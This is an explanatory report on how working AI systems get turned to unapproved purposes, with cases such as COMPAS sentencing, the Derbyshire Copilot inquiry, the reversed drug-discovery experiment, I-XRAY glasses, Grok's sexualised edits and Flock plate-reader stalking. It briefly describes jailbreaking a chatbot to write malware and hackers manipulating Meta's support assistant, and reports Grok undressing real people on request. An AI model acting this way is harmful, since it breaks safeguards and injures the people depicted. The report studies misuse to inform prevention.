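# Unintended use of AI systems that work as designed, and how use-case reviews try to anticipate it

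## What it means for a working system to be misused

An AI system can work exactly as designed and still cause harm because someone uses it for a purpose that nobody approved. Organisations that build or buy AI systems guard against this mainly with use-case reviews and access restrictions. A use-case review is a structured check, carried out before a system is released or sold, of what people will use it for, what else they could use it for, and on what conditions the release or sale may go ahead. An access restriction limits who may use a system, what they may use it for, or which of its functions they may use.

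A recent British case shows the problem on a small scale. In May 2025 Derbyshire Constabulary, an English police force, allowed its officers to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but barred them from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), a senior detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions during criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case information. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog, began investigating in August 2026 and had made no finding by late October. The reported allegations do not concern a fault in Copilot. If they are true, the software produced text on request, and the problem was what the detective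 asked for and did with the answers.

In this case, Microsoft is the provider, the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The police force is the deployer, which puts the system to use, and the detective is the end user, who operates it or acts on its output. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, contracts, marketing and technical documents. Any other use is an unintended use, whether harmful, harmless or beneficial. Misuse is an unintended use that breaks the provider's or deployer's rules or harms someone. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the provider could expect it from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Co-option means using a working system for the user's own unapproved purpose. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definitions of some of these terms.

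Copilot fits these definitions a little awkwardly. It runs on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and so have no single intended purpose. Drafting a justification for a decision is a routine task for such a model. The alleged use was improper mostly because of the force's own conditions. With general-purpose models, the difference between proper and improper use commonly depends on rules that someone has set, and the software itself may not reflect those rules.

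### Four sources of harm

Harm involving an AI system can begin in four ways: the system fails, someone attacks it, it harms people while being used as the provider intended, or it works as designed but someone uses it for a purpose the provider didn't intend. This report covers only the last, though the boundaries between the four aren't always clear.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) draws a finer division from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built on press reports. Her examples of failure include an Arkansas algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people and miscalculated them for more than 19% of beneficiaries. She separates such errors from failures of human oversight, where the people meant to catch a bad output let it through. Copilot also failed British police when it fabricated references to crowd trouble, which West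 Midlands Police then used to justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) calls that episode "misuse", as everyday speech would, but the harm began with a false output. The allegations in Derbyshire, by contrast, would stand even if every sentence Copilot wrote were accurate.

An attack changes how the system behaves. Researchers found, for example, that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane. A system can also cause harm when it is used as intended, without any fault or attack. Starbucks installed a scheduling algorithm to match shifts to expected customer traffic. The algorithm did this, but it left staff with short notice of their shifts and weekly hours that varied widely. Hoffmann calls this integration harm. She classifies "nudify" apps,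 whose developers and users both want the harmful result, as harm by design.

An old but clear example of people misusing a working system involves Google's image search. Antisemitic groups online tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels with the words "Jewish baby stroller". No such product existed, so no other images competed for the phrase, and Google put the ovens at the top of the results. The search engine worked as designed, matching the words in a query to the words beside a picture.

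The distinction between attacks and misuse is the hardest to draw, because people often attack a system in order to misuse it. For example, someone may "jailbreak" a chatbot by wording a request so that it bypasses the model's safeguards, then have the chatbot write malware. The jailbreak is an attack and using the chatbot to write malware is misuse, and a provider may need a different remedy for each.

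Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 to AI failures, by far the largest group. In 48 others she could not tell misuse from harm by design, because an outsider usually cannot see whether someone used an existing model to cause harm or built one for that purpose. The press also favours spectacular incidents. Hoffmann counts an act as misuse only if the person intended harm, so her figures would leave out a detective looking for a quicker way through the paperwork. The sample suggests that failure causes more recorded incidents than anything else, but it doesn't show how often people quietly use working systems for things nobody approved.

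### Risk from an ideal system

Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, define misapplication risk as "the risk posed by an ideal system" when someone uses it for a purpose, or in a manner, that its creators did not intend. Because the definition assumes an ideal system, the risk would remain even if engineers removed every bug, bias and security hole from a product. It might even increase, since a better tool also works better for unapproved purposes.

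Tan and colleagues contrast this with application risk, which comes from the intended use itself and is greater for an autonomous weapon than for a customer-service chatbot. In one of their examples, a slightly inaccurate essay-scoring program does little damage if it only gives pupils feedback on ungraded homework, but a great deal if it marks the national exams that decide university places. A provider that sells the program for exams takes on a high application risk. If the provider sells it for homework and an exam board uses it to mark exams anyway, the program has been misapplied, even though it is the same program with the same error rate.

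Their main example of misapplication is a semi-autonomous car whose driver takes both hands off the wheel, or even leaves the driver's seat, while the car is moving. The driver is still using the car to get somewhere, but outside its operating limits, the conditions under which its engineers designed and tested it to work safely (called the operational design domain in driving automation). So a person can stray from the intended use in purpose, as the detective allegedly did, or in manner, as this driver did.

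Tan and colleagues argue that the size of the risk depends on whether an organisation can prevent, detect and stop misuse. A car could slow to a halt when the weight on the driver's seat drops, although people find ways round such failsafes. A company that sells image-analysis software could flag customers whose inputs look like those of a prohibited application, such as reading character from faces, and then cut them off. Detection is the weak point because providers often cannot see their customers' data, and Tan and colleagues expect that relying on whistleblowers and journalists would leave the vast majority of misuse undiscovered. This is another reason to be cautious about a database assembled from news stories.

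### Who does it, and why

End users are the most obvious people to misuse a system, since they already have access to it. A deployer can do more, because it can change the system's purpose for everyone at once. For example, a police force that buys number-plate cameras to find stolen cars may later search the same records for different reasons. Outsiders may need to steal a password or exploit a flaw to gain access, but sometimes the features open to the public are enough. Hoffmann describes trolls who mass-reported TikTok posts by minority creators, knowing that enough reports could trigger automatic removal even if a post broke no rule.

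One organisation can also hold several of these roles. For example, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. If it builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users, so OpenAI is one step further removed from the people who might misuse its model.

Some people misuse working systems out of malice. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan used a voice-synthesis model from ElevenLabs to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things. Convenience probably explains many more cases, though nobody has good figures. According to TechSpot, Samsung employees pasted confidential code and meeting information into ChatGPT that same year to speed up routine work. They meant no harm. Misuse out of curiosity takes even less planning. For example, a clerk with access to a records system might look up a neighbour simply because it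 is easy to do.

Co-option is harder to recognise when an institution uses a system for a new goal, because the people pursuing that goal may be acting lawfully and in the open. NarxCare is an American tool that gives doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Hoffmann reports that police in some states can obtain the data without a warrant to prosecute both doctors and patients. Prescribers who fear for their licences now rely heavily on the score, and some patients in real pain struggle to get medication. She treats the case as a failure of human oversight. Officials are also using a clinical record for law enforcement, which affects clinical care in ways that no error in the score would explain.

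Which defences might work depends on the motive for the misuse. A clear rule and a decent approved tool may be enough to redirect someone who misused a system for convenience. A forum user determined to humiliate a celebrity will ignore the rule, and an institution with a new goal may be able to rewrite it.

### Unintended uses that help

An unintended use of an AI system can be legitimate. Medicine has long had a counterpart in off-label prescribing, where a doctor prescribes an approved drug for a condition, an age group or a dose that the regulator's approval does not cover. American doctors routinely give amitriptyline, an approved antidepressant, to patients with nerve pain. Confining every drug to its label would deprive many people of treatment that works, and confining every AI system to its stated purpose would similarly prevent beneficial uses. For example, someone losing their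 hearing might use a transcription tool built for office meetings to follow a conversation at dinner, and no sensible provider would want to prevent that.

The comparison with off-label prescribing has limits. A trained professional who knows the patient prescribes the drug, keeps a record and answers for the result. AI systems are often put to new uses without such a professional involved. The drug has also gone through safety trials in people, and some of that evidence applies to the new use. A patient knows they are taking a drug, but an AI system may affect a third party who never agreed to its use and may never learn of it.

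A provider also can't easily block the bad uses and keep the good ones. According to Hoffmann, a safeguard that stops a language model from writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, will probably also stop it from writing some honest emails, because the model lacks the context to recognise malicious intent.

### The older engineering definitions

Engineers studied the gap between designed and actual use well before today's AI. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined use as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse meant over-reliance, where the operator trusts the machine too much and monitors it badly. Disuse meant neglect of automation, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a task without due regard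 for the effect on human performance.

Their "misuse" therefore differs from the misuse defined above. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. This is misuse in the 1997 sense, but in the terms used here it is a system failure that human oversight did not catch, since the crew were using the navigation system for its intended purpose.

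The safety literature still mixes the two senses of misuse, so readers have to check which one an author means. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply the four categories to AI by asking whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended. That is the newer sense, and they warn that people easily take highly autonomous systems beyond their intended scope. But in their worked example, an air traffic controller commits misuse by accepting a recommended landing order without understanding it, even though the imagined system is meant for ordering landings.

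Car makers have gone furthest in writing the problem into a formal standard. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise without any fault. An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems and rests on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption. A car with no broken parts may still be dangerous because its sensors cannot interpret a scene correctly or because the driver misunderstands what the car is doing. Reasonably foreseeable misuse can also trigger such a hazard. For example, a driver may stop paying attention while the car steers and controls its own speed but still needs supervision, or may think a function is on when it is off.

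The standard covers inattention and confusion but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". Draft wording in GlobalSpec's standards catalogue gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Attacks on a vehicle's security fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The driver with the false hand has caused no fault and has not hacked the car in the usual sense, so this plain case of co-option fits neither standard well. The exclusion is understandable for a car maker, but applying it to AI in general would leave out much of what a use-case review is supposed to find.

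### Why testing against a specification misses the risk

A specification states in writing what a system must do and under which conditions. An engineer tests the system by running it in a situation within those conditions and comparing its output with the required output. A driver who climbs into the back seat has taken the car outside those conditions, so no test case covers what happens next. Better specifications can leave fewer such situations untested.

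Tests of how well a system works do little to catch a change in its purpose. A police force might buy face-recognition software to find missing children and then use it to identify people at a protest. The software returns the correct match both times, so the harm comes from what the police do with the match. The software would pass the same tests for either use, because the tests don't measure the purpose of a search.

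Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that safety engineers look for the harm a system could do while meeting its specification, so a developer who shows that a system works as intended has not yet shown that it is safe. She proposes that developers write down operating limits for AI systems, as they do for automated cars, and assess the hazards within those limits. She found no such limits for testers of general-purpose models to use, and judged the models' risks intractable to evaluate because they had so many possible applications.

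Developers test models for misuse, for example through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model. Hoffmann recommends measuring both whether a model can perform a malicious task and how much it adds to the means already available. Much of this work begins with a misuse case, a short written scenario of how a particular actor could use a system to cause harm, modelled on the use cases of software design. Engineers can then turn the scenario into a requirement and test whether the system meets it. The sensor for hands on the wheel presumably began with someone picturing a driver who let go. A test can confirm that the sensor notices when the driver's hands are gone, but it won't cover a driver who fools the sensor with a false hand unless someone has thought of that case.

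## How a system is turned to another purpose

People rarely need elaborate methods to turn an AI system to another purpose. They can reverse the goal that guides the system, use its output for a more serious decision than the one it was designed for, or connect it to another tool. With a general-purpose model, they may only have to ask. Drivers who use driver assistance outside its operating limits are a slightly different case, because they change the conditions of use but not the purpose.

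### Reversing the objective

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for drugs against rare and neglected diseases. One of its programs generates candidate molecules, and other models predict how each candidate would behave in the body. Candidates score higher if they seem likely to act on the disease and, to protect patients, lower if they seem likely to be poisonous. The program then generates more candidates like the ones that scored well.

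A Swiss government laboratory that works on defence against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak at a conference about the misuse of new technology. The staff had never thought seriously about the subject, so they ran an experiment. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how they changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised a candidate's score. In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that passed their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data.

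The generator, its training data and the computer stayed the same. The toxicity models also kept doing the job the company had given them, since a compound that would poison a patient would also poison an enemy. Making those models more accurate would improve both the drug search and the reversed search. Other protective systems can be misused in the same way. If a bank builds a model to find the customers most likely to fall for a scam so that it can warn them, a dishonest employee could sell the results to scammers.

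The experiment caused no harm. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not examine how anyone might make them. Many of the predictions may be wrong, and anyone who wanted to make the molecules would still need a laboratory, skilled chemists and materials that governments control. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how close such a program would bring someone to a weapon, but much better evidence that reversing an objective can be quick and cheap for people who already have the program, understand it and can edit its scoring. A customer using the program through a website with fixed settings could not edit the scoring.

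### Giving the output more weight

A deployer can also change a system's purpose without changing the software, by using its output to decide a more serious question. COMPAS is an American program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), built it for corrections departments, which use the scores to decide how closely to supervise offenders and what treatment to offer them. Someone whose score is too high may be sent to a course they don't need or have to report to an officer more often.

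Judges in Wisconsin saw the scores because the corrections department included them in the reports it wrote before sentencing. One such report was on Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The report included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge still cited the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

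Loomis appealed, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court acknowledged that COMPAS had been developed for the corrections department and not for sentencing, but it allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they gave independent reasons for the sentence and did not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings, including that a score rests on data about groups of offenders and that some studies had questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

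There is a reasonable case for letting judges see such scores. Judges have to assess how dangerous a defendant is anyway, often from a short file and a brief hearing, and a statistical estimate could correct a mistaken impression. The court also thought a low score could help a judge find offenders who could safely stay out of prison, which would be a beneficial unintended use. But even a score that predicts reoffending accurately doesn't measure how much punishment a crime deserves. The court's limits are also hard to enforce, because a judge who has read that a defendant is high risk can't easily set that information aside, and nobody else can check whether the judge has done so.

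It isn't clear that the score harmed Loomis, since the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes another Wisconsin case that gives better evidence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the agreement and gave him two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified at a later hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that term originally without the scores, which suggests that they had added about six months. Brennan told the reporters that he had at first wanted to keep COMPAS out of the courts but had gradually softened his view, so the provider's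 idea of its purpose had changed too.

Police have similarly given face-recognition results more weight than intended. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and returns those that look most like that person. Many of these will show the wrong person, and in a large collection all of them may. Police policies therefore commonly treat a match as a lead to investigate and require other evidence before an arrest.

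In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The match report stated that the result was only a lead and did not give probable cause for an arrest. A Detroit detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He had nothing to do with the theft, and prosecutors dropped the case.

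The software was wrong about Williams, so this was partly a failure. But a tool that looks for similar faces is bound to turn up innocent people who resemble the suspect, which is why the document carried its warning. The line-up added little because the software had already picked Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor, who knew the thief only from the same video, confirmed that resemblance. Repeating a check in this way can make a weak lead look corroborated.

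In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to stop arresting people based solely on a face-recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 of 23 American police departments with detailed records of their face-recognition searches had also arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this went against the department's own policy.

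In both Wisconsin and Detroit, the official who made the decision received the warning along with the output, but it didn't change what the official did. Providers can easily add such warnings, but these cases are a reason not to rely on them when a busy official is given a convenient number or name.

### Joining the system to another tool

Two harmless-looking products can be combined to do something that neither provider offers. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated this with Ray-Ban glasses made with Meta. The glasses have a camera in the frame, and Meta sells them for hands-free photography, video recording and live streaming.

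The students streamed video from the glasses to Instagram, and a computer program detected faces in the stream. It sent each face to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the public web. A language model inferred the person's likely name from the pages where those pictures appeared. The program then looked up the name on a people-search site, which sells or gives away details from public records, and sent the results to an app on the wearer's phone. In many cases the wearer could learn a stranger's name, home address and phone number within a minute or two of looking at them.

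Nguyen and Ardayfio called the system I-XRAY and tried it on classmates and on strangers in public. In their video, one of them greets a woman as if he had met her through a foundation she had worked with, and she believes him. They did not release the code, and they published instructions for getting removed from the face-search and people-search sites. The direct harm was therefore slight, though a stalker or con artist could do a great deal of harm with the same information.

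The glasses streamed video, the search engine matched faces, and the people-search site looked up a name, all without modification. PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to find pictures of themselves, so searching for a stranger misused the service, but PimEyes could not reliably tell whose face a customer had uploaded. Meta could fairly point out that the demonstration would have worked with a photograph from any phone. However, the glasses made capturing a face less conspicuous, since people notice a raised phone more readily than a small light on a spectacle frame.

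A provider would find this kind of misuse hard to anticipate. A team reviewing only the glasses would think of covert filming, and might decide that the light addressed it. The team would notice the risk that people could be identified only if it asked what a customer could do with the video after it left the device. The answer can also change after the glasses go on sale, as new tools come out, even if the glasses stay the same. Police number-plate cameras raise a similar difficulty when agencies connect their records.

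### Asking a general-purpose model

The systems above each had a fairly definite job, but an image model that edits any photograph to match any description does not. Replacing a coat with a swimsuit is a normal request from a clothing company that has hired the person in the picture. If the picture shows a classmate or a colleague, the same edit may be sexual abuse. The difference is whether the person agreed, which the software can't determine from the photograph.

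Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into the social media platform X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users discovered that it would undress real people in photographs on request. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes them using ordinary photographs posted online to make sexualised images of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children. A user could write a short request under someone's photograph, and Grok would alter the picture and post it as a public reply, often where the victim and her acquaintances would see it.

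The New York Times estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of which were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and a sample of 20,000 images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this last figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the certainty of an estimate based on a sample. The group did not examine what users had asked for, so its totals may include pictures that did not begin with a photograph of a real person, though the number of victims would still be very large even after a large correction.

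xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, so in the terms used here this was misuse. But the company had also advertised a "spicy" mode for making racier pictures and video, which makes it harder to say what use it intended. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards were not missing by accident, and that the company had removed them or never built them in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, the case comes close to harm by design, with a provider that forbade the result on paper and did little to prevent it.

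X had also had a chance to consider the danger, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess each year the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, X had produced three of these assessments, none of which mentioned Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk. The assessments treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which does little for a child whose photograph an adult has altered. Apps for undressing people in pictures had existed for years, so xAI could easily have foreseen that users would ask Grok to do the same.

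The company first restricted image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers, who could still use it. In mid-January, IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported, X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the change still obtained sexualised pictures of colleagues in most attempts, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

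Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" three days later but kept the case open, and that the British data protection regulator also began an investigation. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside the question of children's access to pornography, which had little to do with the reports about Grok, after X fixed a flaw in its age checks. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have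 the service blocked in Britain. The European Commission's own investigation of X was also undecided in early December.

By then the EU had banned AI-generated intimate images made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the AI Act and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The new provisions, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), apply to anyone who markets or uses a system that generates such material. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban affects general-purpose tools as well as dedicated undressing apps. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers may put a system on the market only if it has adequate technical safeguards against making these images, such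 as abuse detection. A provider can't avoid the ban just by forbidding the use in its terms.

Enforcement depends on national authorities, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. But under the new ban, a regulator does not have to argue about whether Grok belongs in X's risk reports.

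### How common these uses are

Nobody has a count of how often people use AI systems for purposes the provider did not intend. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt by Google DeepMind to gather cases, collected about 200 media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used abilities the models offered to everyone rather than attacking the model. The most common tactic was faking a person's likeness, and the most common aim was to influence public opinion (27% of cases). The researchers also found uses that broke no provider's terms and weren't plainly malicious, such as political campaigns using synthetic media without telling voters.

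The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only generative AI and ends before most of today's image and video generators came out. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) presents a much larger collection, combining three public databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled each incident according to written instructions and supported every label with a quotation from the records. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

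Following the instructions, the model first records the system's purpose as the provider presents it. It then labels the harm as arising within that purpose, arising from misuse, or unclear, and for misuse it records whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. An error made during the intended use counts as within the purpose, while a system that "worked as designed but was turned to harm" counts as misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues were studying what companies tell investors, however, and their paper gives no total for this label or breakdown by who was responsible.

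The closest published figure for the share of the incidents caused by misuse is 43%, or 3,828 incidents, categorized as "malicious actors and misuse". This category covers people who deliberately used AI to do harm, including those who used a tool built for that purpose, such as an undressing app. It excludes people who meant no harm, such as a judge who relied too heavily on a risk score. It also excludes attacks on AI systems. In April 2026, for example, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to attach other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which the study classes as a security vulnerability. The true share of misuse could therefore be higher or lower than 43%.

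AI failures were the largest group in Hoffmann's sample of 200 incidents, but in the new collection the category for system safety and failures holds only 13% of incidents. Part of the difference arises because the study has separate categories for false information and discrimination, which Hoffmann might count as failures. Part of it probably reflects a real change in what gets reported. In MIT's *Incident timeline*, which classifies the AI Incident Database by similar categories, the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the reported incidents.

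Like Hoffmann's sample, all these collections depend on what journalists report and volunteers submit. About two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from a monitor that automatically groups news reports and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. MIT's *Incident view* adds that reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, which skews the sample. If an insurer quietly uses a marketing score to set premiums, for example, the people harmed may never know. The Wisconsin judges' use of COMPAS came to light because defendants appealed. The databases therefore probably undercount harm from output given more weight than it warrants, and they can't show by how much.

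Allmendinger and colleagues also tested whether companies had warned their investors about the kinds of harm that occurred. American law requires listed companies to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers could compare 1,901 incidents with the company's filings from before and after the incident. For 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, the company did not disclose that type of harm in either set of filings. In most of the fraud incidents, a user or third party had misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements on Facebook with faked video of well-known people.

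That is better than the average, since companies had disclosed nothing relevant for half of all matched incidents, though the share was 33% for system failures. The researchers had expected companies to disclose fraud risks as well as they disclose failure risks, because both seem to threaten the business. They attribute the gap to the fact that scam victims bear the loss and that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Companies that only deployed a system had warned of the relevant risk before 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for those that only provided it. This is discouraging because deployers are often the ones who move a system to a new purpose.

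The 42% figure doesn't directly measure what companies foresaw. A company may leave out a misuse it knows about because it considers it too small to matter to investors, and the omission may be legal. Disclosures can also be very general. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in January 2024 that "unintended consequences, uses, or customization" of its AI tools might affect human rights, privacy or employment. That wording covers almost any misuse and wouldn't help anyone prevent one. The comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

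Regulators can make such harms expensive enough to matter to investors. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). In its preliminary view, Meta had not properly assessed tactics that scammers used repeatedly, including AI-generated impersonations of public figures who appear to have grown rich from an investment. Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements in its annual risk assessments, but according to the Commission the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four. Meta can still contest the finding, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

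## Police number-plate searches as a worked case

Flock Safety sells American police departments cameras that use AI to read the number plates of passing cars. Police have used them to find stolen cars and missing people. Some officers have also used them to follow former girlfriends, and some agencies have run searches that the cameras' owners had ruled out. Outsiders know a good deal about these uses because the software logs every search, and reporters, researchers and campaigners have obtained millions of these entries.

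### What the cameras record and who can search them

A Flock camera photographs every car that passes. Software reads the plate, identifies the make, the colour and features such as a roof rack or a broken window, and stores all of it with the time and place. An officer can type in a plate to see where the car has been, or search by description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. The officer can also put a plate on a "hot list" to get an alert whenever a camera detects it. Flock doesn't require a warrant for any of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, the network has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users, and records 20 billion plate scans a month.

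Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, made the first camera from an Android phone in 2017, after a string of smash-and-grab thefts in his neighbourhood. The company now promotes the network for its intended purpose, solving crimes and finding missing people, and its contracts require police to use it only for "bona fide investigations" of crime. Flock is the provider, each police department is a deployer that decides which of its officers get a login, and the officers are the end users.

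The purpose of searches becomes harder to control once departments share their cameras. A department can open its cameras to one other agency, every agency within a certain distance, the whole state or the whole country. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, reports that an administrator turns on the nationwide option by ticking a single box. Sharing is useful because criminals drive between towns, but it also lets thousands of officers elsewhere search a town's cameras, and those officers answer to their own departments and their own state's laws.

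Flock gives each customer two monthly reports so that the customer can check how people are using the system. One lists searches by the customer's own staff, and the other lists searches of the customer's cameras by outsiders. Both show who searched, when, for which plate and for what stated reason, but not what the search found.

### Officers tracking people they know

The Washington Post reviewed thousands of pages of police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims for an investigation published in August 2026. It found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes, and 46 of the cases involved Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, the new partners of exes, or women they wanted to meet. In the others, the authorities had not said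 whom the officers were watching. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within two weeks.

A police chief in a small Georgia town looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to published search logs. He ran many of the searches between midnight and 4 a.m. The woman could not work out how he always knew where she was, and three times asked mechanics to check her car for a tracker. He eventually told her that he had used Flock. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that he was stalking her. State investigators later arrested the chief for stalking and for misusing the plate reader, but he died before the trial.

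The largest public collection of cases is *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over their automated license plate readers (ALPRs). The database listed 197 incidents in early September 2026 and later 279. The firm gathers cases mostly from news reports and usually makes a separate entry for each officer. It also includes a few cameras whose owner nobody could identify, and innocent drivers whom police stopped because a camera misread a plate, which is a failure of the system. The total is therefore not a count of officers who misused the cameras. It probably grew so quickly more because departments and reporters began checking logs that summer than because misuse increased.

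A partner at one of Flock's investors called the number of cases "infinitesimally small", and 50 officers would be only about one in 2,800 of Flock's active users. But that ratio covers only the officers who got caught, and nobody knows how many similar cases remain in logs that no one has published or read. Some of the officers who were caught had gone undetected for a long time. A Louisiana sheriff's office fired a deputy who had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, but only after a reporter asked about him. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly searched for his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* explains that his searches came to light after the victims looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website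 that collects published search logs.

### Agencies searching for purposes the owner had ruled out

An officer who looks up an ex knows that the search breaks the rules. But an officer who searches another town's cameras for immigration enforcement may be doing what a supervisor wants, and the search may be lawful where the officer works, even if the cameras' owner has prohibited it.

Washington state largely bars its police from helping with civil immigration enforcement. In July 2025, the university researchers asked 48 Washington agencies that used Flock to provide their search logs and sharing settings, and they reviewed records from 35. Eight agencies appeared to have shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol at some point that year. The logs of at least ten police departments also showed Border Patrol searches that the departments had not explicitly authorised. Someone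 at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 camera networks and gave the reason as "ICE", presumably Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports people.

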